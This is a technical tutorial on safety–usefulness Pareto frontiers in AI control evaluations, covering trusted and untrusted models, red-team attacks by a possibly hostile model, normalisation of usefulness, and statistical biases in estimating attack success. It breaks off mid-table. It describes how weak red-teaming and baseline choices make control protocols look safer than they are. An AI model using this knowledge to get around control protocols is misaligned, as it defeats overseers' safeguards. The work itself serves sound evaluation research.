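# Constructing Safety–Usefulness Pareto Frontiers in AI Control Evaluations

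## What a safety–usefulness frontier shows

A safety–usefulness frontier is a curve that plots how much useful work an operator can get from an AI system against how safe the arrangement would be if the system were working against the operator. Researchers draw these curves in AI control, the part of AI safety that develops safeguards strong enough to prevent a system from causing a catastrophe even if it tried. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from Anthropic's alignment team, contrasts control with two other grounds for thinking a system safe. The system may lack the ability to do great harm, or its developers may have good evidence that its aims are sound. Control is for systems that are able to do great harm when developers lack good evidence about their aims. It does not protect against a system capable enough to get around a careful developer's safeguards.

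A control evaluation tests how safe and how useful a deployment is when the main AI system might be hostile. The main system, called the untrusted model, is a strong model that might attack. The trusted model is a weaker one that the evaluators assume will not attack. A protocol is a fixed procedure for using the two models together, and a red team is the people or models that search for the most damaging attack. Protocols usually have adjustable values, such as a threshold. A setting is a protocol with all of these values fixed, and the evaluators measure each setting.

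The labels "trusted" and "untrusted" are assumptions about a model. An untrusted model may be perfectly well behaved, but nobody has ruled out that it isn't. If everybody could trust the strongest model, there would be no need for a protocol. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists among its open problems how humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" can together oversee "untrusted smarter systems". The caution in the word "relatively" also applies to one of the points on the chart below.

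Without a protocol, the operator can give every task either to the trusted model or to the untrusted model with no safeguards. Evaluators use the usefulness scores of these two arrangements as baselines. A setting's normalised usefulness is the share of the gap between the baselines that it recovers, so trusted-only scores 0 and untrusted-only scores 1. The failure rate is the probability, per task, that an attack succeeds. Safety, the other axis, is one minus the failure rate under the strongest attack that the red team found.

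### Two sets of runs behind every point

Each dot on the chart is an operating point, the pair (usefulness, safety) for one setting. Measuring it takes two experiments.

To measure usefulness, the evaluators run the setting on a set of tasks with the untrusted model working honestly, and score the resulting work. To measure safety, they run the same setting with the untrusted model attacking as well as the red team can make it, and count how often an attack succeeds. Each measurement needs its own experiment. The honest runs contain no attacks, so their failure rate would be zero at every setting, even with no safeguards. In the attack runs, the quality of the remaining work depends on how much honest work the red team has the model do, so it can't be used to estimate the quality of an honest model's work.

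So the two numbers in the pair (0.80, 0.70) apply to different situations. If the model is honest, the operator recovers 80% of the gap and there are no attacks. If it is hostile, an attack on a task succeeds with probability 0.30, or more if a better attack exists, and the 0.80 no longer applies. The operator does not know which situation holds, and the evaluation gives no estimate of how likely each one is. An operator who put the chance of hostility at 1 in 100 could multiply that by 0.30 to get a 0.3% chance of a successful attack on a given task, but the 1 in 100 would have to come from outside the evaluation.

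The honest-task and attack experiments therefore have to use the same setting. Suppose a lenient setting gives usefulness 0.80 and safety 0.70, and a strict one gives 0.40 and 0.90. If the evaluators took usefulness from the lenient setting and safety from the strict one, they would plot (0.80, 0.90). This point looks better than either setting's actual result, but no operator can achieve it. The mistake can easily happen by accident when one team runs the honest tasks, another runs the attacks, and somebody adjusts a threshold between the two runs.

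*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI systems take over AI research. One is the percentage of subversive actions that an organisation's oversight catches in controlled experiments where an AI system is explicitly instructed to subvert normal work. Because the misbehaviour is staged, the paper treats this metric as evidence of the oversight's capacity, not of the oversight achieved in real work. The same applies to the safety coordinate of an operating point. It estimates what would happen under attack, so it would be equally informative if no model ever attacked.

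The plotted safety also depends on the red team. In a passage about people who misuse AI systems, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real adversary might put in far more effort. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that they don't share blind spots. Even so, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen, as Casper and Mindermann point out, so the plotted safety is optimistic.

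### Dominance, and a worked example

Once several settings have been scored for safety and usefulness, some can be ruled out because another setting Pareto-dominates them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for researchers in computing and electrical engineering, gives the standard criterion that one option Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any metric and better on at least one. The term is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, whose *Cours d'économie politique* appeared in 1896–1897.

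For operating points with usefulness u and safety s, both of which the operator wants high, the definition reads:

(u₁, s₁) dominates (u₂, s₂) if u₁ ≥ u₂ and s₁ ≥ s₂, and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

The last condition prevents two identical points from dominating each other. The frontier is the set of operating points that no other available point dominates. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), a paper on raising early alarms when a dialogue or an AI agent's task is going wrong, uses the same relation for accuracy and earliness. It constructs the frontier by pooling all the operating points from all the methods under comparison and removing the dominated ones.

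In this invented example, A and B are two settings of the same protocol, and A is more cautious than B. C is a setting of a different protocol.

| Setting | Normalised usefulness | Safety | Failure rate | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted-only | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | yes |
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 | yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.35 | no |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes |
| Untrusted-only | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |

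A quick way to find the frontier by hand is to start from the most useful point, move towards the least useful, and keep a point only if its safety is higher than that of every point before it. Untrusted-only comes first and stays, with a safety of 0.40. B (0.70) stays because it is safer. C (0.65) is dropped because B is both safer and more useful, so an operator who can run B has no reason to run C. A (0.90) and trusted-only (1.00) both stay.

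Five points make ten pairs, and the only case of dominance is B over C. The other nine pairs are trade-offs, where a gain on one axis means a loss on the other. Dominance is therefore a weak criterion, because it removes options that nobody should want but does not rank the rest. The remaining options are all formally equally valid until someone introduces a preference, as *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) says of methods for anonymising data.

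Pareto dominance is a weak test, but it can still rule out options in real data. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) altered surveillance video to protect the people in it and plotted each alteration by how well software could still detect anomalies and how much private information leaked. Masking and blurring formed most of the frontier, while the settings that relied on removing the background were clearly inferior, so a reader can reject them without deciding how much to value privacy.

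The trusted-only point, in the top left corner of the invented chart, has a safety of 1.00 because the evaluators assumed that the trusted model does not attack. No red team measured it. The 0.40 for untrusted-only was measured by a red team, which attacked with no safeguards in place and succeeded on 60% of tasks. Casper and Mindermann call it a core research gap that the alignment of AI systems which oversee other AI systems is "itself unverified", and a trusted model is in that position whenever a protocol has it check the stronger model's work. A and B also use the trusted model, so every safety figure in the example except untrusted-only's rests on the evaluators' assumption. If the assumption were false, the figures for A and B would probably be wrong too.

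### Why a curve and not one score

A weighted average of safety and usefulness would make results easier to rank, but the weights would have to set how much usefulness is worth a given loss of safety. *Knowledge Manifold Optimization for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a similar problem in another field. Its developers first ranked promising research directions by a weighted sum of six quantities, then kept the quantities separate and searched for a Pareto frontier. They had no empirical or theoretical basis for trading one quantity against another, and they concluded that the weights were "normative rather than learned".

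In the invented example, the top-ranked setting depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on usefulness, trusted-only ranks first with a score of 0.90. Lowering the safety weight to 0.7 puts A first with 0.75. Equal weights put B first, also with 0.75, and a safety weight of 0.3 puts untrusted-only first with 0.82. Every point on the frontier is the best choice for someone, so an evaluator who publishes only the weighted score has chosen the winner by choosing the weights. The score also fails to distinguish settings on the frontier that lose under the chosen weights from settings that are off the frontier. Under equal weights, C scores 0.625 and trusted-only scores 0.50, so C ranks higher even though it is the only setting in the table that nobody has a reason to pick.

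Reporting one operating point per protocol avoids the weights but can mislead readers about which protocol is better. Suppose the designers of the first protocol had published only A, at (0.40, 0.90), and the designers of the second had published only C, at (0.60, 0.65). Neither point dominates the other, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the first protocol is for cautious operators and the second for operators who need more work done. But when the first protocol is run less cautiously, at B, it beats C on both axes, so it is the better choice at C's level of usefulness. A and C differ mainly in how cautious the designers chose to be.

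B dominates C, but C is only one setting of the second protocol. A stricter setting might reach (0.45, 0.95), for example, and dominate A. Until someone measures more settings, we know only that this one is worse than B. Krishnamachari writes of tests at a single workload that "A single working point is not an evaluation; it is an anecdote", and the remark applies fairly well to tests at a single level of caution. He recommends plotting each method's points as its adjustable value changes and comparing the resulting frontiers, so that authors can't pick a flattering point and readers can apply their own limits.

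An operator who will accept a failure rate of at most 0.15 per task can choose between the points with safety of at least 0.85, which are trusted-only and A, and takes A, the more useful of the two. An operator who will accept 0.35 takes B. The operators don't have to agree with each other or with the evaluators about how much safety is worth. If the limit falls between two measured points, an option exists at that limit only if the operator may switch between settings at random.

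The curve also shows how much safety is lost for each gain in usefulness. Moving from trusted-only to A gains 0.40 of usefulness and loses 0.10 of safety. Moving from A to B gains another 0.40 but loses 0.20, and moving from B to untrusted-only gains only 0.20 and loses 0.30. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* mentions a common rule of thumb for smooth curves, which is to choose the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply and further risk starts to add much less usefulness. Here that would be B. The rule is handy when nobody has stated a preference, but it is hard to recommend for safety. The position of the bend depends on how the evaluators scale the axes, and being at the bend does not make a failure rate of 0.30 per task more tolerable.

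A setting is on the frontier only relative to the other settings tested and the way they were measured. *BlurDriving* (2026), a study that tuned visual blur for drivers in virtual reality, found a wide spread of Pareto-optimal settings but no measurable improvement in driving performance from personalising the blur. It cautions that Pareto optimality holds only relative to the chosen objectives, the part of the design space sampled and the sensitivity of the measurements. In a control evaluation, the corresponding factors are how the honest work is scored, which settings are run and how skilled the red team is. If B were removed from the table, C would join the frontier even though its usefulness and safety had not changed.

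## Putting usefulness on a scale between the two baselines

Usefulness starts out as an ordinary test score, such as the percentage of programming tasks that a setting gets right. A score of 64% means little by itself. If the untrusted model gets 65% when it works without safeguards, the setting gives up almost nothing, and if the untrusted model gets 95%, the setting gives up a great deal. Normalised usefulness, u, takes both baselines into account:

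u = (P − T) / (U − T)

Here P is the raw score of the setting, T is the raw score of the trusted model working alone, and U is the raw score of the untrusted model working alone. With T = 40%, U = 70% and P = 64%, the baselines are 30 points apart and the setting scores 24 points above the trusted model, so u = 24/30 = 0.80.

The unit of the raw score cancels, so the formula works for both percentages and marks out of ten. As long as U is higher than T, the formula also keeps the settings in the same order of usefulness, so the same settings are on the frontier whether the usefulness axis shows P or u.

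Researchers who study model routing use the same formula. A router sends each query either to a weak, cheap model or to a strong, expensive one, to get most of the strong model's quality for a fraction of the price. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, called the ratio "performance gap recovered", with the weak model's score in place of T and the strong model's in place of U. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) applied it to strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels, and Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, applied it to image classifiers as well as language models. None of this work involves an attacker, but control evaluations measure usefulness on honest runs, so most of what these researchers have learned about the ratio applies there too.

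Normalising is useful because raw scores are hard to compare across sets of tasks. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, averaged accuracy over every possible rate of passing questions from a small model to a large one. Passing questions on at random scored 0.76 on a set of yes/no questions, while the best realistic method scored 0.52 on a set of common-sense questions. Warren and Dras note that the accuracies of the two models determine the absolute values, so the scores are mostly useful for ranking methods on one dataset. Dividing by the gap between the baselines addresses that problem but creates several others.

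### The standard error of u

All three scores are estimates, so u inherits three errors. Differentiating the formula with respect to each score shows how small errors dP, dU and dT combine:

du = [dP − u dU − (1 − u) dT] / (U − T)

If the errors are independent, their variances add once the coefficients are squared, which gives the standard error:

SE(u) = √[var P + u² var U + (1 − u)² var T] / (U − T)

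Statisticians call this the delta method. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With 500 tasks for each score, the running example has var P = 0.00046, var U = 0.00042 and var T = 0.00048. The square root is 0.027, and dividing by the gap of 0.30 gives a standard error of about 0.09. The 95% interval around 0.80 is roughly 0.62 to 0.98, which is wide for 1,500 runs.

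Suppose the trusted model is much better, with T = 66%, U = 70% and P = 69.2%. The setting still recovers 80% of the gap. The square root hardly changes, but the divisor is now 0.04, so the standard error is about 0.67. An evaluator would need about 27,000 tasks per score to bring the standard error back to 0.09. The delta method is also unreliable here because it assumes that the errors are small compared with the gap. The measured gap has a standard error of 2.9 points, so roughly one time in eleven the trusted model would get the higher score, making the denominator negative. A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the tasks, works better for a lopsided error like this one.

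Running all three arrangements on the same tasks helps a great deal. For each task, let p, w and t be the results of the setting, the untrusted model and the trusted model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The error in u then depends on how much the following quantity varies from task to task:

e = p − u w − (1 − u) t

The standard error of u is the standard deviation of e, divided by √n and by the gap between the baselines. If the protocol and both baselines pass a task, e is 1 − u − (1 − u) = 0, and if all three fail, e is also 0. Very easy and very hard tasks therefore add no noise here, though they would if each score came from its own sample of tasks.

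In the best case, the untrusted model and the setting both pass every task that the trusted model passes, the untrusted model also passes some extra tasks, and the setting passes a share of those. Then u is the share of the extra tasks that the setting passes. In the example with the 30-point gap, that is 120 of 150 tasks, and the standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.03. In the example with the 4-point gap, it is 16 of 20 tasks, and the standard error falls from 0.67 to 0.09. The second is a big improvement, but only 20 of the 500 tasks in that experiment provide any information about u.

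Real models won't do quite this well, since each usually passes some tasks that the other fails, and the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. For example, *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) replaced the cheapest model in a routing pool and found that 7 rows of results shifted on a 30-task benchmark, but 2 rows also shifted for a tier whose model had stayed the same. The paper concluded that the shift did not establish a narrower gap between the models. Control evaluators can check for this kind of noise by repeating each baseline at least once.

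### Averaging over several sets of tasks

Many evaluations cover more than one kind of work, and the order in which evaluators average and divide can change the score, even though either order is arithmetically valid. Suppose there are two equally large sets of tasks. On one, the gap between the baselines is 2 points and the setting recovers all 2. On the other, the gap is 40 points and the setting recovers 10. Dividing first gives ratios of 1.00 and 0.25, which average 0.625. Adding the points first gives 12/42, or 0.286.

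The pooled figure is an average of the ratios weighted by the size of each gap. The two methods differ by an exact amount:

pooled u = mean of the ratios + (covariance of gap and ratio) / (mean gap)

In this example the covariance is −7.125 and the mean gap is 21, so the pooled figure is lower by 0.339. It is lower because the setting does worst where there is most to recover.

Physics teachers ran into the same problem with normalised gain, the improvement between two tests divided by the greatest improvement possible. In *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*, Zu (2026) cites a proof by Bao that the gain calculated from class averages generally differs from the average of the students' own gains. Zu shows that the two agree for students who start with equal scores. These students also have equal gaps between their starting score and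 the maximum, because the maximum mark is the same for everyone. In control evaluations the top of the scale varies too, so for the two calculations to agree, the gaps themselves have to be equal, or at least unrelated to the ratios.

Zu also reports a finding by Navarrete and collaborators that measurement error can create an apparent link between starting scores and normalised gains where none exists. This can affect comparisons of ratios across sets of tasks, because the trusted model's score T appears in both the numerator and the denominator of u. If the trusted model scores well by chance on one set of tasks, T is too high and u comes out too low (as long as P is below U). A table of results could then suggest that a protocol works best where the trusted model is weakest, even if the pattern is due only to chance.

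The pooled figure seems the better headline result for most purposes. A mean of ratios gives every ratio equal weight, even one from a narrow gap, which can have a standard error of 0.67. The mean of ratios makes sense when the sets represent equally important kinds of work and every gap is wide. Ratios can't be averaged task by task with pass/fail scores, because the gap is zero on every task that both models pass or both fail.

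### A share of which gap?

A setting that recovers 0.9 of a 5-point gap adds 4.5 points to the trusted model's score, while one that recovers 0.6 of a 40-point gap adds 24. The first scores much higher on the usefulness axis, but an operator might reasonably regret giving up the trusted model's safety for 4.5 points.

In a 2024 study of routing, Ong and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B, and calculated the score at which a router recovers half the gap between them on three benchmarks. On MMLU, which uses multiple-choice questions, that score was 75 against GPT-4's 81. On GSM8K, which uses school mathematics problems, it was 75 against 86. On MT Bench, where a language model marks open-ended answers out of ten, it was 8.8 against 9.3. The same ratio of 0.5 therefore meant 92%, 87% and 95% of GPT-4's score. The shortfall on GSM8K was nearly twice that on MMLU, which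 would matter to a user who cares about wrong answers.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SATER*, call a related problem "performance gap bias". When the small model is nearly as good as the large one, a router can recover most of the gap by sending only a few questions to the large model, so it can score very well even if it sends many easy questions to the wrong model. The same could happen in a control evaluation if the tasks are too easy to separate the two models. A cautious setting would reach a high u because few tasks would need the untrusted model, and that u would be a poor guide to usefulness on harder work.

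The ratio also depends on which two models the evaluators chose. Suppose a developer upgrades the untrusted model, raising U from 70% to 80% and P from 64% to 68%. The protocol completes more tasks, but u falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Or suppose a better trusted model raises T from 40% to 55% while P stays at 64%. Then u falls to 0.60, although the operator gets as much work done as before. A fall in u after an upgrade is therefore not evidence that the protocol got worse.

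Ong and colleagues tried the same routers, without retraining, on two other pairs of models. Averaged over a range of budgets (the area under a normalised curve), one router recovered 0.80 of the gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral, 0.76 of the gap between two Claude 3 models and 0.74 of the gap between two Llama 3.1 models. Another recovered 0.76, 0.77 and 0.77. The ranking of the two routers reversed when the models changed. I would not be confident that the reversal is real, though

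, because MT Bench has only 160 questions and even random routing had 95% intervals of about ±0.02 to ±0.03.

Evaluators who change either model need to measure its baseline again. On another benchmark in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, the software looked up stored results by price tier instead of by model, so replacing the cheap model could change the cost of a row but not its success, in any of the 480 rows. A control evaluation that reuses a stored T after swapping the trusted model would make the same mistake, and evaluators could not detect it from the resulting u.

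### Values below 0 and above 1

The formula allows u to fall below 0 or rise above 1. A setting scores below 0 if its safeguards spoil so much work that the trusted model alone would do better. It can score above 1 if the two models are good at different things, which is common. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that different models led its mathematics, coding and logic benchmarks.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, give a way to work out how far above 1 a setting's u could go. They define the gain on each task as the strong model's chance of being right minus the weak answer's. The best router uses the strong model only when this gain exceeds a non-negative threshold. Suppose the gain is 70 points on half the tasks and −10 on the other half. The gap between the models is the average gain, 30 points. A router that used the strong model only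 on the first half would gain 35 points averaged over all tasks, so u would be 35/30, or 1.17.

The ratio is meaningless when the two models perform about equally well. Hao and colleagues combined two image classifiers that each scored around 82% and reached up to 90%. If the weak baseline had been 81.9% and the strong one 82.1%, u would have been 40.5, and swapping them would have made it −39.5. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats the ratio as invalid whenever the weak model beats the strong one. A control evaluator should do the same, and should also withhold u when the gap between the baselines is positive but within its margin of error.

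Some evaluators clip u, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This makes the chart tidier but biases any average. If a protocol recovers the whole gap and is measured on many sets of tasks, each with a roughly normal error of 0.67, clipping lowers every estimate above 1 to 1 but leaves most of those below 1 unchanged, so the average drops to about 0.75. A protocol that recovers nothing would average about 0.25 rather than 0.

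Clipping can also conceal faults in the experiment. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to rebuild 522 software packages. They scored each attempt between a floor, the number of tests that an empty package passes, and a ceiling, the number that the original code passes. In an early sweep, 22 packages seemed to pass everything because the tests could run an installed copy of the original instead of the generated code. Another result reached 212% of its ceiling, which clipping alone would have turned into a perfect score. The published scores are clipped, but only after a check on which code the tests ran.

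### Weak baselines and missing costs

A badly run baseline usually makes the protocol look better than it is. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) shows how much the prompt can affect a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a model for each of 2,919 coding tasks. The average score was 41.41% with a bare prompt and 47.74% when the prompt included statistics on how the candidate models had performed on each type of task.

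If a poor prompt lowers U from 70% to 64% in the running example, u rises from 0.80 to 1.00 and the safeguards appear not to reduce usefulness. Lowering T by 6 points instead raises u to 0.83. Both mistakes make the protocol look more useful than it is, and protocol designers are likely to spend more time on the protocol's prompts than on the baselines'. Giving the protocol and both baselines the same tools, time limits, number of attempts and care with prompts avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues treated their ceiling the same way. One installed package passed 79 tests, but 41 of them depended on a compiled component that no rebuilt version could have, so they ran the original source through the same process as the generated code.

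Even with good baselines, u measures only the quality of the finished work. Two settings that each score 64% have the same u, even if one needs ten minutes of a reviewer's time per task and the other needs none. The extra information in *Agent-as-a-Router* raised the score but lowered the score per dollar from 1.97 to 1.71, which implies the cost rose by about a third. Noorani and colleagues set separate budgets for samples from the weak model and calls to the strong one, since more of either can increase accuracy.

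Delay also needs its own measure. Shen and colleagues counted the extra text a system generates when a small model tries a question, fails and hands it over. For one small model, their training cut this overhead from an average of 304 tokens (pieces of text) to 6. Accuracy alone would reflect almost none of that improvement.

It is better to report hours, money and delay beside u than to subtract them from P, because subtracting them would again mean choosing weights on the operator's behalf. But if a firm deadline makes late work useless, that work should count as a failure in P, T and U.

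### One system under several conventions

Jin and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much these choices matter. They compared their system, LEGO, with a simpler one that used the same model and had five attempts to correct its code after seeing test results. Their main scores weight every package equally and count a failed run as zero. They also published scores that weight each package by the number of tests between its floor and ceiling. The row below that excludes failed runs is based on their counts, which include 83 unusable runs for LEGO and 180 for the simpler system.

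| Convention | LEGO | Simpler system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, failed runs count as 0 | 0.513 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Packages weighted by number of tests | 0.464 | 0.270 | 0.194 |
| Failed runs left out | 0.610 | 0.485 | 0.125 |
| Simpler system gets one attempt | 0.513 | 0.217 | 0.296 |
| Simpler system gets eight attempts | 0.513 | 0.344 | 0.170 |

Giving larger packages more weight lowered both systems' scores by about 0.05 but changed the difference between them by less than 0.002. Weighting can affect other comparisons more, because a protocol that failed mainly on the widest gaps would lose much more than its rival.

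Leaving out failed runs cut the difference by more than a third, because the simpler system failed more often and so had more zeros removed. Giving the simpler system one attempt instead of five increased the difference by half. In this study, the treatment of failures and the number of attempts given to the simpler system mattered far more than the weights. They are also the choices least likely to appear in a chart's caption.

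### What to publish beside u

Every published u should come with P, T, U and the number of tasks. For the running example, that could be as short as "u = 0.80 (P = 64%, T = 40%, U = 70%; 500 tasks, the same for all three)". A reader can then see that the setting adds 24 points over T, work out a rough standard error, and recalculate u if a better baseline appears.

If there are several task sets, evaluators should report the raw scores for each and say whether the headline figure pools the points or averages the ratios. They should also name both models and give the prompts, the number of attempts and how they treated failed runs. Ideally, they should also publish whether each arrangement passed each task, because readers need those results to calculate the paired standard error and can't recover them from three percentages. If the gap between the baselines is too small to measure, evaluators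 should report the raw scores without u.

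## Estimating safety against the strongest attack found

Usefulness is an average over honest tasks, so running more tasks makes it more accurate. Safety depends on a maximum over attacks, and no number of extra tasks makes up for an attack that nobody tried. Let A be the set of all attacks open to the untrusted model under a given setting, and let f(a) be the failure rate when it uses attack a. The setting's true safety is

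s = 1 − max f(a), over every a in A

A red team can try only some of these attacks and may miss the strongest, so the safety it reports is, apart from sampling noise, an upper bound on the true safety. If the best attack it finds succeeds on 30% of tasks, the reported safety is 0.70. Finding a stronger attack could lower that to 0.50, but further searching could not raise it above 0.70.

Researchers who test privacy face the same asymmetry. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result only slightly. A number, ε, sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a training method's true ε from the ε that tests can demonstrate. The demonstrated ε is only a lower bound, because nobody can search every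 dataset, record and test. The paper calls it a "moving target", since new tests can only raise it. But privacy researchers also have proofs, which give an upper bound on ε. For DP-SGD, the standard private training method, some tests come within 30% of the proven limit, so the true value lies in a fairly narrow range. A control evaluation usually has no such proof, so it gives an upper bound on safety but no lower bound above 0.

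In the same study, Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that left the proven limit on ε unchanged but brought the ε found by tests close to 0. They write that either the filtered method is more private than the proof shows, or the existing tests miss some privacy leakage. Similarly, when a red team finds only weak attacks on a control protocol, the protocol may be safe, or the red team may have missed stronger attacks.

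### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

Searching too little for attacks makes a setting look safer than it is, while picking the highest of many noisy attack success rates makes it look less safe than it is.

Suppose a red team tries 20 attacks, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 tasks. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Some measured rates will exceed 10% by chance, and the red team reports the highest. The highest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum is 10 + 1.87 × 3 = 15.6%. (An exact binomial calculation gives 15.9%.) The evaluators would therefore report a safety of about 0.84, although the true safety against every attack they tried is 0.90.

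Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Picking the best-looking of several settings causes the same bias in the opposite direction. The table gives the expected highest rate for other numbers of attacks and tasks, again with every true rate at 10%.

| Attacks tried | 100 tasks each | 400 tasks each | 1,600 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.5% | 11.7% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 15.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% |
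| 100 | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.9% |

The example above is an extreme case because all 20 attacks are equally strong. If some are stronger than others, part of the top-scoring attack's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates this part for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. If the true values have standard deviation d and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the real share of the lead over the average is d²/(d² + e²). If d and e are both 3 percentage points in the example, and the average is still 10%, the highest measured rate is 17.9% on average, but the attack that produced it has an average true rate of 14.0%. The strongest of the 20 attacks has a true rate of 15.6% on average, and the red team often fails to pick it.

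Running every attack on the same tasks reduces the bias, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises all the rates together and doesn't favor any one attack. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess in the first example falls from 5.6 points to 4.0.

The bias is worth correcting even though it errs on the side of caution, because its size depends on how the evaluators worked and not on the setting. A team that adds 80 equally good attacks to its 20 lowers the reported safety by about 2 points without discovering anything, while a team that tries a single attack has no winner's curse. A less thorough search therefore makes the setting look safer in two ways, because it is more likely to miss strong attacks and its estimate has less downward bias. Evaluators also can't rely on the bias to offset an attack that the red team missed, because nobody knows how strong that attack is.

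### Choosing on some tasks and measuring on others

The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of tasks, run it on a fresh set, and report only the second result. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the second result. With 20 equal attacks, the expected result is now 10%. In the example where the attacks differ, it is 14.0%, the true rate of the chosen attack. That is still below the 15.6% of the strongest attack tried, so reported safety is again an upper bound on average.

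Testing the chosen attack on 100 fresh tasks adds only 100 runs to the 20 × 100 = 2,000 used to choose it. The need for more tasks is a bigger constraint than the extra runs. If the evaluators have just 100 tasks and use half for choosing and half for testing, the standard error of the reported rate grows from 3 points to 4.2. The red team also chooses less reliably, and the average true rate of its chosen attack drops from 14.0% to 13.2%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes about 225 fresh tasks, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 900. When failure rates are very low, even 900 tasks may not produce a single successful attack.

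Reusing the same tasks in every round inflates the final score further. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, language models repeatedly revised their instructions against one fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A red team that keeps refining its attacks on the same tasks can expect to overestimate their success in a similar way. Hu and Tang also found that testing on 64 unused questions was enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, though any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

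Cross-validation makes better use of scarce tasks. With five folds, the evaluators choose an attack on 80 tasks, measure it on the other 20, and repeat until every task has been used once for measurement. In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) tested this on a 40-asset investment problem with 100 observations. Scoring the chosen portfolio on the data used to select it overestimated its performance, while five-fold cross-validation underestimated it because each choice used less data. For a red team, such an underestimate makes the attack look weaker than it should and so overstates safety. Cross-validation also needs a selection rule that the evaluators can rerun from scratch, such as taking the top scorer from a fixed list, because people can't forget what they learned on the previous fold.

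Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the data many times and average the results to report how well a language model performs after someone has searched for a good prompt. When the candidates were nearly tied, confidence intervals for a rule that always picks the top scorer contained the true value only 89.8% of the time. Intervals for a rule that averages over all the candidates, giving more weight to the better ones, contained it 93.7% to 96.0% of the time. But red teams shouldn't copy the second rule, because a hostile model that can carry out the strongest attack has no reason to use a weaker one. With the weights in the study's main experiments, two attacks with failure rates of 10% and 40% would produce a figure of 27%, which understates the risk from such a model.

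Re-testing the chosen attack on fresh tasks corrects only for random error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme for matching refugees to cities in which no method could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation, which estimates outcomes with a predictive model, still showed employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data does not fix this, because the matching method can exploit systematic errors in the predictions, and a second model trained on new data can repeat those errors. Directly counting how often each of 20 attacks succeeds avoids relying on predictions. But if an automated scorer does the counting, the red team may pick an attack whose harmless results the scorer wrongly counts as successes. The scorer will repeat this error on the fresh tasks, so people should check a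 sample of the results by hand.

### The privacy-defence study

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives the clearest evidence of how badly a weak search can mislead. The paper re-tested five ways of training an image classifier, four designed to protect privacy and one included to show how standard tests can fail. Each offered some protection without a proof, in the hope of higher accuracy than DP-SGD allows. The attacker tried to tell whether a given image had been in the training data. The paper measured leakage as the share of training images the attacker identified while wrongly naming only 0.1% of other images as training images.

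Aerni and colleagues found three faults in earlier evaluations. The first was averaging the attacker's success over the whole dataset. To show what this can hide, they invented a "name and shame" defence that reveals only whether one particular person's record is in the data. That person has no privacy, but in a dataset of 50,000 records the usual score changes by at most 1 part in 50,000, so the defence passes. Averaging can also hide exposure in real data. Across roughly 20,000 classifiers trained without any defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attacker identified 4% of training images overall but identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

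The second fault was using attacks that were outdated or not adapted to the defence. The third was comparing new defences with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD baseline with accuracy above 80%, which made it easy for a new method to look more useful.

The researchers corrected the first fault by planting 500 test images that imitated the most exposed images in real data, and measuring leakage on those alone. They corrected the second by adapting the attack to the two defences for which the standard attack seemed unsuitable. They also tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy. This left its formal guarantee practically meaningless, but it made the comparison fair because the other defences had no guarantee either. Where a defence had adjustable privacy settings, they tuned these for the most privacy possible with at least 88% accuracy.

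| Training method | Accuracy | Leakage, standard test | Leakage, stronger test | Increase |
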